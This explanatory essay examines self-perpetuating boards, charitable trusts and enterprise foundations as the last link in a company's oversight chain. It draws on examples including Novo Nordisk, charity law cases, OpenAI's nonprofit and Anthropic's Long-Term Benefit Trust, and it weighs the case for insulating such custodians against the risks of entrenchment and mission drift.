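# Boards and trusts that choose their own successors as the last overseers of a company

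## What a self-perpetuating board is and why oversight can end with one

A self-perpetuating board is one whose members elect their own successors. Most American charities are nonprofit corporations, and most of those have self-perpetuating boards, according to *Let Charitable Directors Direct* (Katz, 2005). Such boards are rarer at the top of businesses, but *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists IKEA, Rolex, Hershey and the AI company Anthropic among the businesses that a foundation, trust or charity controls. OpenAI also has a nonprofit above it. A body in this position is a custodian, meaning it sits at the top of a company's control structure and holds its power for a purpose, without profiting from it as an owner would.

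An oversight chain is a sequence of bodies in which each can appoint, remove or overrule the one below it. In outline, employees at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk answer to managers, managers answer to the chief executive, and the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Above the board is a foundation. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), Danish foundations that own companies at a minimum appoint the company's directors, in cooperation with minority investors, and ratify mergers and changes of capital. Most also want to approve the choice of chief executive.

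A foundation has no shareholders, and in Denmark its board typically elects its own members. A government agency, the Foundation Authority, can replace a board, though Thomsen notes that it rarely does. The agency may check only whether the board follows the law and the foundation's charter, and it cannot intervene in business decisions. So if a board follows both but picks mediocre directors for the company year after year, nobody above it can replace it for that.

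### The regress

Behind this is an old argument, usually put as the question of who guards the guardians. Suppose that a body with power over others is safe only if another body can check it. The company's board checks the chief executive, and the foundation checks the board. Something must then check the foundation, perhaps a regulator, and something must check the regulator. Because the number of bodies is finite, the chain must either end at one that nobody oversees or return to an earlier one. Anyone who starts from the supposition must therefore accept a circle of oversight or make an exception for at least one body.

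Circular oversight is not always a fault. In a democracy, voters choose a parliament, the parliament writes laws and sets up regulators, and the laws bind the voters. A self-perpetuating board is also a circle, and about the smallest there is, since each member depends on colleagues for the next term. Members can use this power to restrain one another, but they can also use it to deny another term to a colleague who tries to restrain them.

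*Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero's 2023 opinion for the California Supreme Court, describes how a member of a self-perpetuating board lost her seat after suing her colleagues. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a charity whose directors were its only members. In May 2017 she sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. At the board's elections that November, the four nominated and seconded one another, nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts threw out her claims because she was no longer a director. The Supreme Court reversed them, reasoning that directors could otherwise end any such lawsuit by declining to re-elect the person who had brought it. There had been no trial, so the court assumed her account of the facts was true, and it decided only that she could continue the lawsuit.

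The regress applies to every company, so it doesn't by itself set self-perpetuating boards apart. In an ordinary company, the chain ends with shareholders, whom nobody elects and nobody can dismiss. The usual defence of leaving them unsupervised is that they lose money when their mistakes make the shares fall. Economists would call the shareholders principals and the directors agents who act on their behalf. It is hard to say who a nonprofit's principal is. *Members as Monitors in Search of the Ideal Nonprofit Principal* quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Brody, who wrote that most state laws on nonprofits create "agents without principals", perhaps without intending to. A self-perpetuating custodian is unusual because the people at the end of the chain have no stake of their own in the company and answer to nobody who has one.

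### Other ways to fill a board

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company, usually with one vote per share. They can also make proposals, inspect the books, and sell to a buyer who wants to replace the board. How much control these rights give them varies. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed in 1932 that when ownership is spread among enough small shareholders, management can become a self-perpetuating body while owning almost none of the company. *Members as Monitors* likens nonprofits without members to the companies that Berle and Means described. Investors today are less willing to accept having no say. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, issued shares without votes in 2017, institutional investors complained and major stock indexes excluded it.

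A nonprofit can also have voters, whom the law calls members. They may be donors, users of the service or anyone else the founding documents name. *Members as Monitors in Search of the Ideal Nonprofit Principal* surveyed the law in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In forty-six of these jurisdictions, bylaws cannot take away members' right to inspect the books. Thirty guarantee members the power to remove directors they elected, at least for cause, and at least forty let members sue directors for breach of duty. Few charities have voting members, who are mostly found in clubs, unions and trade associations.

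Someone outside the board can also appoint its members. Thomsen's Danish examples are the founding family, a royal academy and, formerly, the Ministry of Justice. The two methods can be combined, with an outsider appointing some members and the board choosing the rest.

A board often ends up choosing its own members when nobody arranges otherwise. Under California law, a nonprofit has no members unless its articles or bylaws provide for them. Without members, the board alone can approve most decisions that would otherwise need their consent. The same rule applies when the directors are the only members, as FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* shows. Boards may set term limits for directors or qualifications for new ones, but state laws generally do not stop directors from voting for themselves, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*.

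### Money and duty

A nonprofit may earn a surplus of any size, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980. The nonprofit can pay people reasonably for their work, but must use everything else for its mission. The constraint doesn't apply to a company it controls. Novo Nordisk, for example, can pay dividends to outside investors and market salaries to its managers, while the foundation that controls it spends its own share of the dividends on its purposes. Board members of a nonprofit can still gain fees, standing and influence from their seats, which their colleagues can renew.

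Board members also owe a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who manages property or power on behalf of another. For trustees, Katz divides it into loyalty (putting the trust's interests before one's own) and care (using reasonable skill). Some American lawyers would add a duty of obedience for directors of charitable corporations, which would hold them to the original mission unless it has become impossible, illegal or impracticable. Katz opposes this, arguing that founders who want a fixed purpose can already set up a trust, and that those who want a board free to adapt should have a legal form that allows it. He concedes that the argument works best for donors who know the difference between a trust and a charitable corporation.

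A court enforces these duties only when somebody brings a case. Who may do so depends on the legal form.

### Four legal forms

The simplest self-perpetuating board is that of a nonprofit corporation without members. A founder files articles of incorporation with a state office, and from then on the sitting directors fill the seats. In California a court can remove a director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, if another director or the state's attorney general asks it to. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142* limits who may sue over misuse of charitable assets to the corporation itself, its members if it has any, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue in that office's place. Customers and ordinary donors are not on the list. The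 corporation may not make distributions, and Guerrero adds that a majority of the directors must be people who neither draw other pay from it nor have a relative who does.

A donor, called the settlor, creates a charitable trust by signing a document that obliges trustees to use the donated property for a charitable purpose. The document normally names the first trustees and sets out how later ones are chosen, and it can let the remaining trustees choose them. A court can remove a trustee for serious misconduct. The attorney general can sue to enforce the trust, and in Delaware so can the settlor or a person the settlor designates, under Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025). Apart from reasonable pay for the trustees, the trust's money may go only to the charitable purpose.

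Trustees have much less freedom than directors to change what the money is for. The board of a charitable corporation can generally amend the articles to adopt a different charitable purpose. Katz admits that accountability to a mission "may seem vacuous" when the board can rewrite the mission. Trustees must keep to the settlor's purpose until they have fulfilled it or can no longer carry it out. A court may then redirect the property to a purpose close to the original, under a doctrine called cy pres.

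A purpose trust serves a stated purpose, which need not be charitable, and has no individual beneficiaries. English law generally refuses to recognise such trusts. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes the reason a judge gave in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." The attorney general fills that role for charities, but nobody does for a private purpose.

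Delaware law recognises a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment" and lets the founder name an enforcer in the trust document, who has the power to take the trustees to court. If the document names nobody, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company and trust disputes, can appoint one. The Delaware General Assembly revised these rules in August 2025 in *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*. A person with an interest in the purpose beyond that of the general public may now ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust document excludes this. The document can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

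The trust document determines who appoints and removes the trustees. The property may be used only as intended, and people who receive payments in the course of that use do not become beneficiaries with rights of their own unless the document makes them so. Only a court or a formal modification can change the purpose. For a formal modification, all serving enforcers must either consent or state in writing that they do not object.

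The founder therefore has wide discretion over who can enforce the trust. A founder can name an energetic enforcer and let others sue as well, or give a friend the sole right to sue. Both trusts would be valid, and an outsider could not tell them apart without reading the documents.

An enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, is a foundation that controls a company. Typically an entrepreneur gives the company's shares to the foundation and cannot take them back. In the Danish version, as Thomsen describes it, the board usually elects its own members and owes its duty to the foundation and its charter. The foundation has no shareholders who could bring a claim in its name, so enforcement falls mainly to the Foundation Authority. The Authority can demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer and, as a last resort, replace the board. Dividends from the company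 pay for research, education, art or social projects, and the charter often makes preserving the company a goal in itself.

Elsewhere in Europe the rules differ, and few countries have a law written for such foundations. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025) is a template for legislators. It would let a foundation serve private ends, such as supporting the founder's family, so an enterprise foundation need not be a charity. The foundation's board would have to be somewhat independent of the company the foundation owns. Legislators could give supervision to an agency or a court, or keep public supervision light and rely on an internal supervisory board. Thomsen was one of the two lead drafters, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation helped pay for the work. The template comes from people who want more of these foundations, though that does not make it wrong.

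### Choosing, deciding and correcting

Arguments about custodians often conflate who chooses the custodian, what it may decide, and who can correct it. Calling a board "self-perpetuating" means only that it chooses its own members.

The answers vary independently. A Danish foundation board and the board of a California charity without members both choose their own members, but the Danish board needs a public agency's approval to change its charter, while the California board can usually adopt a new charitable purpose by its own vote. Outside appointment does not determine the other two answers either. An academy that appoints a board member, for example, may have no power to remove that person. A custodian can also be wholly free of investors but have few decisions to make, in which case its independence is of little use to anyone.

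Courts and regulators can act against a board that breaks the law or its own charter. If a board is honest but wrong, only someone who can dismiss its members at will, as voting shareholders often can, is able to act against it. Most self-perpetuating boards and trusts face some legal correction, but nobody can dismiss their members at will. People disagree about how much that matters.

Supporters of self-perpetuating boards value their insulation, arguing that the best guardian of a purpose is one that investors, managers and politicians can neither remove nor reward. Critics reply that the same protection allows entrenchment, in which sitting members keep themselves and like-minded successors in power however badly they perform. Others would accept such bodies only under a public supervisor (an attorney general, court, charity regulator or foundation authority) that is able and willing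 to act against them.

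## The case for a custodian that answers to no owner

The argument for insulating a custodian from owners starts with the fact that some purposes lose money. If these purposes were always profitable, ordinary owners would pursue them anyway, and nobody would need a custodian. Greyston Bakery, an American company owned by a nonprofit, hires people without interviews, applications or background checks, because it exists to give work to people other employers turn away. Some of them presumably cost more to train than the workers an ordinary bakery would pick.

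Another argument is that whoever can remove the custodian can make it put money ahead of the company's purpose, and the threat of removal is usually enough. A company can't count on keeping investors who sincerely share its purpose, because they may sell their shares one day, and the highest bidder will often be the person who expects to get the most money out of the company.

It follows that nobody with a financial stake should be able to remove the custodian. That alone doesn't justify a self-perpetuating board, because a court or a royal academy has no stake either and could appoint its members. Defenders therefore also need to argue that people committed to a purpose are the best judges of who else shares it. A founder can write a purpose down in one sentence, but applying it takes judgement, which sitting members have practised and can look for in candidates.

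Brakman Reiser (2011) concludes in *Charity Law's Essentials* that society must trust charities to police their own missions, because it has reason to distrust outsiders with the job. Fidelity to a mission is very hard to measure. She thinks too few donors will watch a charity and withhold their money if it strays. A government that enforces missions may end up influencing what they are, and charities would lose the autonomy that lets them take unpopular positions. But she insists that a group must govern each charity, because people who have to discuss a decision with colleagues can challenge one another's reading of the mission. She complains that American charity law largely fails to require this.

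### Why people trust a firm without owners

Henry Hansmann's 1980 article on nonprofits, which named the nondistribution constraint, also explains why people would deal with a firm that has no owners. Under his theory, known as contract failure, buyers normally protect themselves by checking what they paid for and going elsewhere if it falls short, but sometimes they can't check. If a donor gives $100 to feed a family abroad, the owner of a for-profit relief company could spend $60 on food and keep $40, and the donor, who will never meet the family, would not find out. Expecting this, the donor gives nothing, so even an honest company loses the donation.

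The managers of a nonprofit could also spend only $60 on food, but they could not lawfully keep the other $40. This gives the donor some protection by weakening the managers' motive to cheat, though it doesn't help the donor judge quality. The protection is weaker if managers can take the $40 in some other form, such as an inflated salary.

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund argue that Hansmann's theory, in which customers prefer nonprofits when they can't judge quality, is outdated. By his reasoning students would prefer nonprofit colleges, but applicants can now learn a good deal about quality from university rankings. Most dental practices are for-profit even though patients often can't judge the work, and nonprofits own Patagonia, though its customers can judge a jacket. Hwang and Lund propose that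 a purpose motivates employees, who then need less pay in shares, and that employees and others can hold a company to its purpose if it is specific enough. Their longer article, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, contends that shareholder control is one of several ways to keep managers from serving themselves. But they call insulation from shareholders a "double-edged sword", since shareholders also deter waste.

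Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, defend Hansmann's theory. They reply that nobody needs a foundation's reassurance to buy furniture from IKEA, but that people do need some assurance about what the foundation will do with IKEA's profits. That seems right for IKEA, but it is less help when a custodian's purpose concerns how the company itself behaves. Investors in the company, whom the nondistribution constraint doesn't bind, can still profit when the company cuts corners. The custodian has to restrain them, and Hansmann's theory doesn't show that it will.

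### Boards that no shareholder can dismiss

In two 1983 articles, *Agency Problems and Residual Claims* and *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen asked why such a board would do its job. A residual claim, such as a shareholder's claim on a company, is a right to whatever money remains after a firm has paid everyone it owes. A charity that relies on donations does better without residual claims, because donors would expect the holders to take the gifts for themselves.

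Somebody must still watch the managers. Fama and Jensen's answer is to have managers propose and carry out decisions while a board approves the important ones and monitors the results. Companies do this too, but a lax charity board doesn't have to fear shareholders or a hostile buyer. Fama and Jensen argued that charity boards therefore have few voting managers, and that their members are often substantial donors who serve without pay. People who keep giving their own money or time have a reason to see it well spent, and their willingness to give reassures other donors.

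Much of this applies poorly to a custodian of a large company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $3.6 billion in 2023 from dividends and other investments, so nobody can discipline its board by withholding donations. Trustees who contribute no money also lack that way of showing outsiders their commitment. The division of work does apply. Eldar and Ørberg recommend that the company have its own board and executives, which lets the nonprofit's board monitor them without getting involved in daily business.

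### Independence from whom?

Lawmakers have mostly worried about founders and large donors. Denmark requires that at least a third of an enterprise foundation's board be independent of the founder and the founder's family. In the United States, a private foundation (roughly, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from one or a few donors) faces a tax of up to 200 percent if it holds more than 20 percent of a business and doesn't sell the excess in time. Other American nonprofits can control companies with few restrictions. Eldar and Ørberg think this emphasis is misguided and that independence from the company's investors matters more.

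A nonprofit may control a company for the income or to influence how the company behaves. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Rolex and IKEA collect profits and give money away. Others, such as Greyston's owner or OpenAI's nonprofit as it was before 2025, want the company itself to behave in a certain way. Outside investors also want profit, so they broadly agree with a nonprofit that wants income, though they may disagree about when to pay it out, whereas a nonprofit that wants good behaviour is asking them to give up money.

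Donors who own no part of the company have no such conflict. They gave because they cared about the purpose, and their involvement may well protect it. If they were also investors, they could use the nonprofit to raise the value of their own shares. Eldar and Ørberg give the example of Elon Musk, an important early donor to OpenAI's nonprofit. They see no inherent problem with him serving on its board, but they would if he also held a stake in the company it oversees.

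Investors can influence a custodian in two ways, by donating to it in the hope of favours or by making the company depend on their capital. Eldar and Ørberg's main example of dependence is from 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no power to overrule the board, but it had a 49 percent economic stake and could hire OpenAI's staff and build a competitor. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, despite the board's formal independence.

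Eldar and Ørberg propose that nonprofits disclose who else has invested in the companies they control, and that their boards be independent of anyone with a financial interest in those companies. When they wrote, they knew of no country that required either. They would also give a company that exists to produce income a legal duty to pay its nonprofit owner a reasonable share. For companies with a social purpose, they suggest certification where someone can check the result, as with a bakery that hires the long-term unemployed. They doubt that anyone could certify responsible AI development, because there is no clear measure of it. Instead, they would have the nonprofit report on how its company pursues that purpose, and let a public authority investigate and, in bad cases, remove the nonprofit's board. So they accept that investors should have no hold over a custodian, but think it should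 still answer to someone.

Their confidence in founders is open to question. They cite a Danish government survey in which 64.4 percent of enterprise foundations paid out nothing for their purposes in 1982, and link many such failures to self-dealing by founders' relatives and associates. They reply that later laws brought this self-dealing under control, but then the improvement came from the laws rather than the founders' good intentions.

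The distinction between income and behaviour also limits the evidence for insulation. IKEA's success doesn't show that a custodian will sacrifice money for a purpose if IKEA pursues profit much as its competitors do. Eldar and Ørberg compare employees' ratings on Glassdoor and find 3.8 for IKEA against 3.6 for the retailer Target, and 3.7 for the brewer Carlsberg against 4.3 for Heineken. These ratings are a crude measure, but they don't suggest that foundation ownership makes a company a better employer.

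### The reasons given for AI companies

OpenAI needed more capital than donations could supply, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. Eldar and Ørberg describe how it instead set up a for-profit company, controlled by a nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Profits above the cap would go back into the mission. In the 2026 version of their article, they add that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which lifted the cap, seems to move it towards the kind of company that exists to earn income for a nonprofit.

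Anthropic's reasoning, published in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, begins with its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. This form legally allows directors to put caution ahead of profit, but it gives them little reason to do so if the shareholders who elect them prefer profit. Directors elected by a trust have to satisfy the trust, rather than shareholders, to keep their seats.

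In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) present the trust as an experiment to test whether corporate governance can help a transformative technology develop safely. The trust brings together experts in AI and ethics and gives them the power, over time, to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the arrangement, so they are describing something they helped to build.

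The trust also applies the idea that committed people should choose their successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) explained that sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said that it needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Sitting trustees may be well placed to notice such a gap in their own expertise.

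Anthropic did not insulate the trustees completely. Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describes a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors remove them, and argues that the risk of installing such guardians can explain the switch. This is prudent for the investors. But if whoever can remove a custodian can make it put money first, then a large enough group of Anthropic's investors can make the trustees do that.

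### What a custodian without shares may still want

The weakest step in the case for insulation is the assumption that people with no financial stake will serve the purpose. Without shares, they have one less motive to betray it, but they can still use their position for personal benefit. Eldar and Ørberg mention a foundation that spent its entire income maintaining a holiday house used mainly by its own board members, until the regulator stepped in and the board had to sell the house.

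Other rewards are harder to spot. Overseeing a famous company brings prestige, which a member can lose by falling out with colleagues. Members may also find it painful to overrule a chief executive who is a friend. Ideology can mislead them too. People who care deeply about a purpose often favor one interpretation of it, and may take a candidate's agreement with that interpretation as proof of commitment to the purpose.

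A defender can answer that shareholders also have friends and opinions, as well as a financial stake, so removing that stake is still an improvement. But a financial stake also penalises people for their mistakes. A large shareholder who keeps a bad chief executive out of friendship loses money, whereas a trustee who does the same may lose nothing. In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026) examined nonprofit hospitals and judged nonprofit governance relatively weak for a similar reason, that decision makers' own fortunes are less closely tied to the organisation's goals than in for-profit firms. Losing this incentive matters less where profit is a poor guide to the organisation's purpose, as it may be for AI safety, but trustees then need some other reason to be attentive.

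Even conscientious trustees depend on managers for information, because a handful of part-time members can't inspect a large technical company by themselves. The executives they are supposed to check usually decide what they see. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has dealt with this by employing a couple of hundred people, many with backgrounds in medicine or biotechnology, and by having former Novo Nordisk executives on its board. Those former executives know which questions to ask, though some of the people they question may be old colleagues.

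## The case that such bodies entrench themselves and drift

Critics and defenders of self-perpetuating boards both start from the fact that outsiders cannot remove the members. Critics conclude that nobody will correct the members either. At an ordinary company, an investor who thinks bad directors are keeping a share at $60 when it could be worth $100 can buy shares, vote for better directors and keep the gain. A self-perpetuating board has no shares for sale and holds no election that an outsider could win. Anyone who wants to improve it has to spend their own time and money, and any benefit goes to the purpose the board serves rather than to them.

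Mayer (2003) argues in *Donor Intent* that charities that raise money from the public have to keep their donors, government agencies face political pressure and businesses face markets, but a foundation with an endowment has little besides momentum to keep it on course. Mayer, a lawyer who advised nonprofits, was writing about grant-making foundations, but a foundation funded by a company's dividends is in much the same position.

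The members also decide who joins them. If they have gone wrong, the people most likely to put things right are those who disagree with them, and the members have little reason to appoint such people. The argument holds even if trustees are neither greedy nor foolish, as long as they sometimes choose badly and nobody outside the board can undo the choice.

### Four ways to fail

Entrenchment makes a board's failures last, but it isn't a failure in itself, because an entrenched board can still use its power well. Critics often lump together self-enrichment, idleness, mission drift and capture by management, though these have different causes and some are much harder to notice than others.

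Self-enrichment is the easiest of these problems to notice. The Boston Globe found that the Paul and Virginia Cabot Charitable Trust paid one trustee, Paul Cabot Jr., more than $5.1 million between 1998 and 2002, while giving only about $2 million to charity. *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022), a Philanthropy Roundtable guide for donors, includes the case and warns that paid members of a permanent foundation may go along with poor decisions to keep their pay.

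Board members can also do business with the charity they govern. Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, surveyed 5,115 American nonprofits. About 21 percent had bought or rented something from a board member or a member's company in the previous two years, as had more than 41 percent of those spending over $10 million a year. Most said they had paid the market price or less, and under 2 percent said they had paid more. Chief executives answered the questionnaire, and they may have made their organisations look better than they are. Even so, the survey gives little reason to think that most boards enrich themselves at their charity's expense.

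A board can fail through inactivity as well as self-dealing. In Ostrower's survey, 26 percent of boards did not check at least every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission, and only 17 percent were very active in monitoring their own performance. Paying board members didn't seem to help much, since paid boards had better attendance but were no more active in overseeing finances or evaluating the chief executive.

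Boards that choose their own successors can also mistake inaction for prudence. Jeff Raikes, who ran the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2014, warns in a Philanthropy Roundtable article that third- and fourth-generation trustees tend to protect the institution's reputation by avoiding risks. Growing assets don't prove that a board is idle, though. The foundation behind the Milton Hershey School runs an annual surplus of more than $850 million, which News From The States attributes to legal limits on what it may fund.

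Mission drift occurs when a body gradually departs from its founding purpose without formally deciding to abandon it. This can happen even if every trustee is honest and hard-working.

A board captured by management serves the people it should oversee. Ostrower found that boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in financial oversight and in setting policy. Their organisations were also less likely to have an outside audit or a policy protecting whistleblowers. She controlled for size and other differences, but the cause could run the other way, since passive boards may be more likely to give their chief executive a vote.

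Courts can do little about a board that breaks no law, so the failures most likely to last are honest ones, such as timidity, too much trust in the chief executive or a misreading of the purpose.

### Drift and the founder's wishes

Much of the writing on drift comes from Americans who want foundations to keep following their founders' wishes, which they call donor intent. In a section titled "Dangers of Self-perpetuating Boards", Mayer complains that only the sitting directors can make sure that new ones care about the founder's aims, and that they often invite people for unrelated reasons, such as friendship. He calls relying on the directors for this, particularly in perpetuity, "unwise at best". A founder can write a clause forbidding the board to change the purpose, but in a nonprofit corporation the directors might delete that clause and then change the purpose. When Mayer wrote, New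 York was the only state that required a court to approve such amendments.

A board can also drift without amending anything. Donn Weinberg told Philanthropy Roundtable that trustees with their own agendas start to reinterpret the founder's words. He added that if the early trustees don't honour the founder's wishes, later ones never will.

The Daniels Fund in Denver drifted within a few years of its founder's death. Bill Daniels had listed the causes and regions he wanted to support, and some of the amounts, but had not explained the principles behind the list. By Philanthropy Roundtable's account, professional staff who hadn't known him and saw the world differently then helped create a culture unfriendly to his vision. The board eventually reversed course. Its first seven members had included people like Linda Childears, who felt that the staff did not think as Daniels had, a comparison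 no board member could have made from memory three generations later.

It is hard to tell drift from sensible adaptation. The fund's directors later decided to support veterans' causes, which Daniels had not named, because he was a veteran and they were sure he would have loved it. They were probably right, but the directors of a drifting foundation could say the same just as sincerely. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Safeguarding your donor intent is worth the effort* distinguishes changing the means from changing the mission. The distinction is reasonable, but a self-perpetuating board decides for itself which of the two it is changing.

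This literature has a political slant. Martin Morse Wooster, who wrote a book about donor intent, called the debate "largely ideological" in a passage that appears in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A History of Mission Drift* (2007). He thought that people who make fortunes tend to be conservative or libertarian, while those who end up running their foundations tend to be liberal. He argued in Philanthropy Daily that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the Pew Charitable Trusts had all left their founders' ideals behind. But in *The Marvin Schwan Foundation and the perpetuity of foundations*, he said he knew of nothing shady done by those foundations' executives. If he is right, drift doesn't require dishonesty. However, he picked famous cases, which don't show how often foundations drift.

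Stone (1975), a law professor and former Treasury official, had nearly the opposite worry from Wooster's. In *The Charitable Foundation*, he complained that small self-perpetuating groups, often the donor's family and associates, ran many foundations and chose directors from a narrow and fairly uniform set of people. He wanted to limit how long donors could stay in control, so that foundations would respond better to a changing society, but he valued their independence and opposed any government regulation of which grants they made. Stone would have liked some of the changes that Wooster deplored, but neither trusted a small group to choose its own successors well.

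### Whom boards invite

Research on recruitment supports the claim that boards look for new members in their own circles. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and the think tank Pro Bono Economics analysed answers from 2,194 trustees for *Trusteeship* (2025). The trustees' average age was 65, and only 8 percent were 44 or younger. Some 57 percent came from professional families, compared with 37 percent of the working population. According to *CC30* (2025), a summary of the findings by the law firm Withers, only 6 percent of trustees had applied through an advert, while the chair had asked 29 percent to join and another board member had asked 25 percent. An earlier survey with a different design, reported in UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission report on trustees urges greater diversity* (2017), similarly found that 71 percent of trustees had come through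 an informal process.

These boards do admit newcomers. Half of the trustees in the 2025 survey were in their first such role, and 36 percent had served two years or less. Most governed small charities, often as volunteers, and large charities seem to take more care when they recruit. According to ICAEW's *Trustee recruitment and induction*, 84 percent of large charities consider what skills and backgrounds the board lacks, compared with 53 percent of all charities. People of the same age and class can also disagree about an organization's purpose. The surveys therefore show that boards recruit people they know, but not that they recruit people who agree with them.

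Ostrower's survey comes closer to measuring the consequences. Boards that gave weight to a candidate's friendship or acquaintance with a sitting member were less active in every role except fundraising. Friendship may make members reluctant to question one another, or boards that don't expect much work may be content to recruit friends.

Board members may choose people like themselves even when they care more about ability. *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) mathematically models a body with two groups of members. In each period one member leaves at random, and the others vote on a replacement, with one candidate from each group. Members want colleagues who are talented and colleagues from their own group, but they value talent more. In the basic model, a group with a comfortable majority picks the more talented candidate from either group. A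 group that could lose control by admitting one more outsider may prefer a less talented candidate of its own, because whoever has control decides all later appointments. This incentive is stronger when members expect to stay longer.

The model is theoretical and contains no data on real boards. It also allows for a better outcome, in which both groups choose on talent and everyone gains. But it shows how people who sincerely want able colleagues could still turn them away, whether or not the majority is faithful to the purpose.

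### An illustration with assumed numbers

Even a board that tries hard to choose good successors can lose its purpose through ordinary mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a board has five members who each serve a single five-year term, and one leaves each year. All five, including the one leaving, choose the replacement by majority vote. The founder's first five members are all faithful to the purpose. As long as faithful members have a majority, they try to choose faithful successors, but each appointment has a 10 percent chance of bringing in someone who isn't.

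After five years the board consists entirely of new people. It has a wrong majority if at least three of the five appointments went wrong. If each goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong appointments. With p at 10 percent, they add up to 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent. A century has twenty separate sets of five appointments, so the chance that at least one set has a majority of wrong appointments is 1 − (1 − 0.00856)²⁰, or about 16 percent. Doubling the error rate to 20 percent raises this chance to about 70 percent.

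| Chance that one appointment goes wrong | Wrong majority in one set of five | At least one in twenty separate sets | At least one when every year's board counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 16% | 33% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 70% | 91% |

The figures for twenty sets are lower bounds because they leave out most of the boards that sit during the century. Suppose the appointments in years four, five and six are mistakes. The first set of five contains two of these mistakes and the second contains one, so neither set has a majority of bad appointments. But the board in year six consists of the people appointed in years two to six, and three of those five appointments were mistakes. The last column includes boards like this.

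A wrong majority then reproduces itself. Its three members can outvote the other two on every appointment. If a faithful member leaves, the majority grows to four, and if one of its own leaves, it appoints another. Five years later it has chosen the whole board. While faithful members held the majority, a bad appointment was harmless if they kept it until that person's term ended. Once they have lost it, waiting for terms to end no longer corrects the mistake.

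A wrong majority could also appoint faithful people by mistake, but if it misjudged one candidate in ten, a board with no faithful members would take more than two centuries, on average, to regain a faithful majority. A better objection is that the example assumes the wrong members vote together. Three people who misread a purpose in three different ways may not, and the two faithful members could then still decide some appointments.

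The example also assumes that mistakes are independent, which understates the risk for a board that recruits among friends. Suppose instead that in one five-year period out of ten a persuasive chief executive suggests all the candidates and every appointment goes wrong, while in the other nine none does. The average error rate is still 10 percent, but the chance of a wrong majority in any one set rises from 0.9 percent to 10 percent, and the chance of at least one over twenty sets is 88 percent. A mistake can also make the next one less likely, if a bad appointment alarms the board into taking more care.

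An outsider who could halve the error rate to 5 percent would reduce the twenty-set figure from 16 percent to about 2 percent. The effect is so large because a wrong majority takes at least three mistakes. An outsider who could only dismiss a wrong majority after it formed could still keep it from lasting. Either kind of outsider could also mistakenly block or remove faithful people.

Members may also adapt to outside checks. In Moisson and Tirole's model, when an outsider occasionally forces a candidate on the majority, the majority becomes less sure of keeping control and may favour its own people earlier to build a safety margin. Rewards for choosing on merit, or fines for failing to, don't have this side effect in the model.

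### Elected boards entrench themselves too

Defenders can reply that elections don't prevent entrenchment or drift. Berle and Means wrote that management could become a self-perpetuating body in companies with voting shareholders. A shareholder with a tiny stake has little reason to study the candidates and will often vote for the ones the board proposes. Moisson and Tirole apply their model to company boards as well as to academic departments and unions.

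Organisations under outside pressure can drift from their purpose too. Mayer points out that the American YMCA began as an evangelical Christian organisation and became much more secular, even though it is a public charity, which he considers more constrained than an endowed foundation. Outside pressure can even cause drift, if the people whose money an organisation needs want something other than its original purpose.

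The reply weakens the claim that self-perpetuating boards are uniquely bad, because most shareholders are passive most of the time and boards can make themselves hard to remove. But the worse a company's directors do, the cheaper its shares become and the more an investor stands to gain by replacing them. Nobody gains more from replacing a custodian as it does worse. Ostrower's survey is also some evidence against the reply. Boards with at least one director elected by the organisation's members were more active in several roles, including financial oversight and monitoring programmes, though active organisations may simply be more likely to hold elections.

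However, shareholders who remove a board usually do it for higher returns, and a custodian exists partly to resist that pressure. The critics have good reason to say that a custodian's mistakes can last for a very long time. That is a reason to let somebody correct the custodian, but it gives no reason to think that investors would do so to protect the company's purpose.

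## The case for a public supervisor above the custodian

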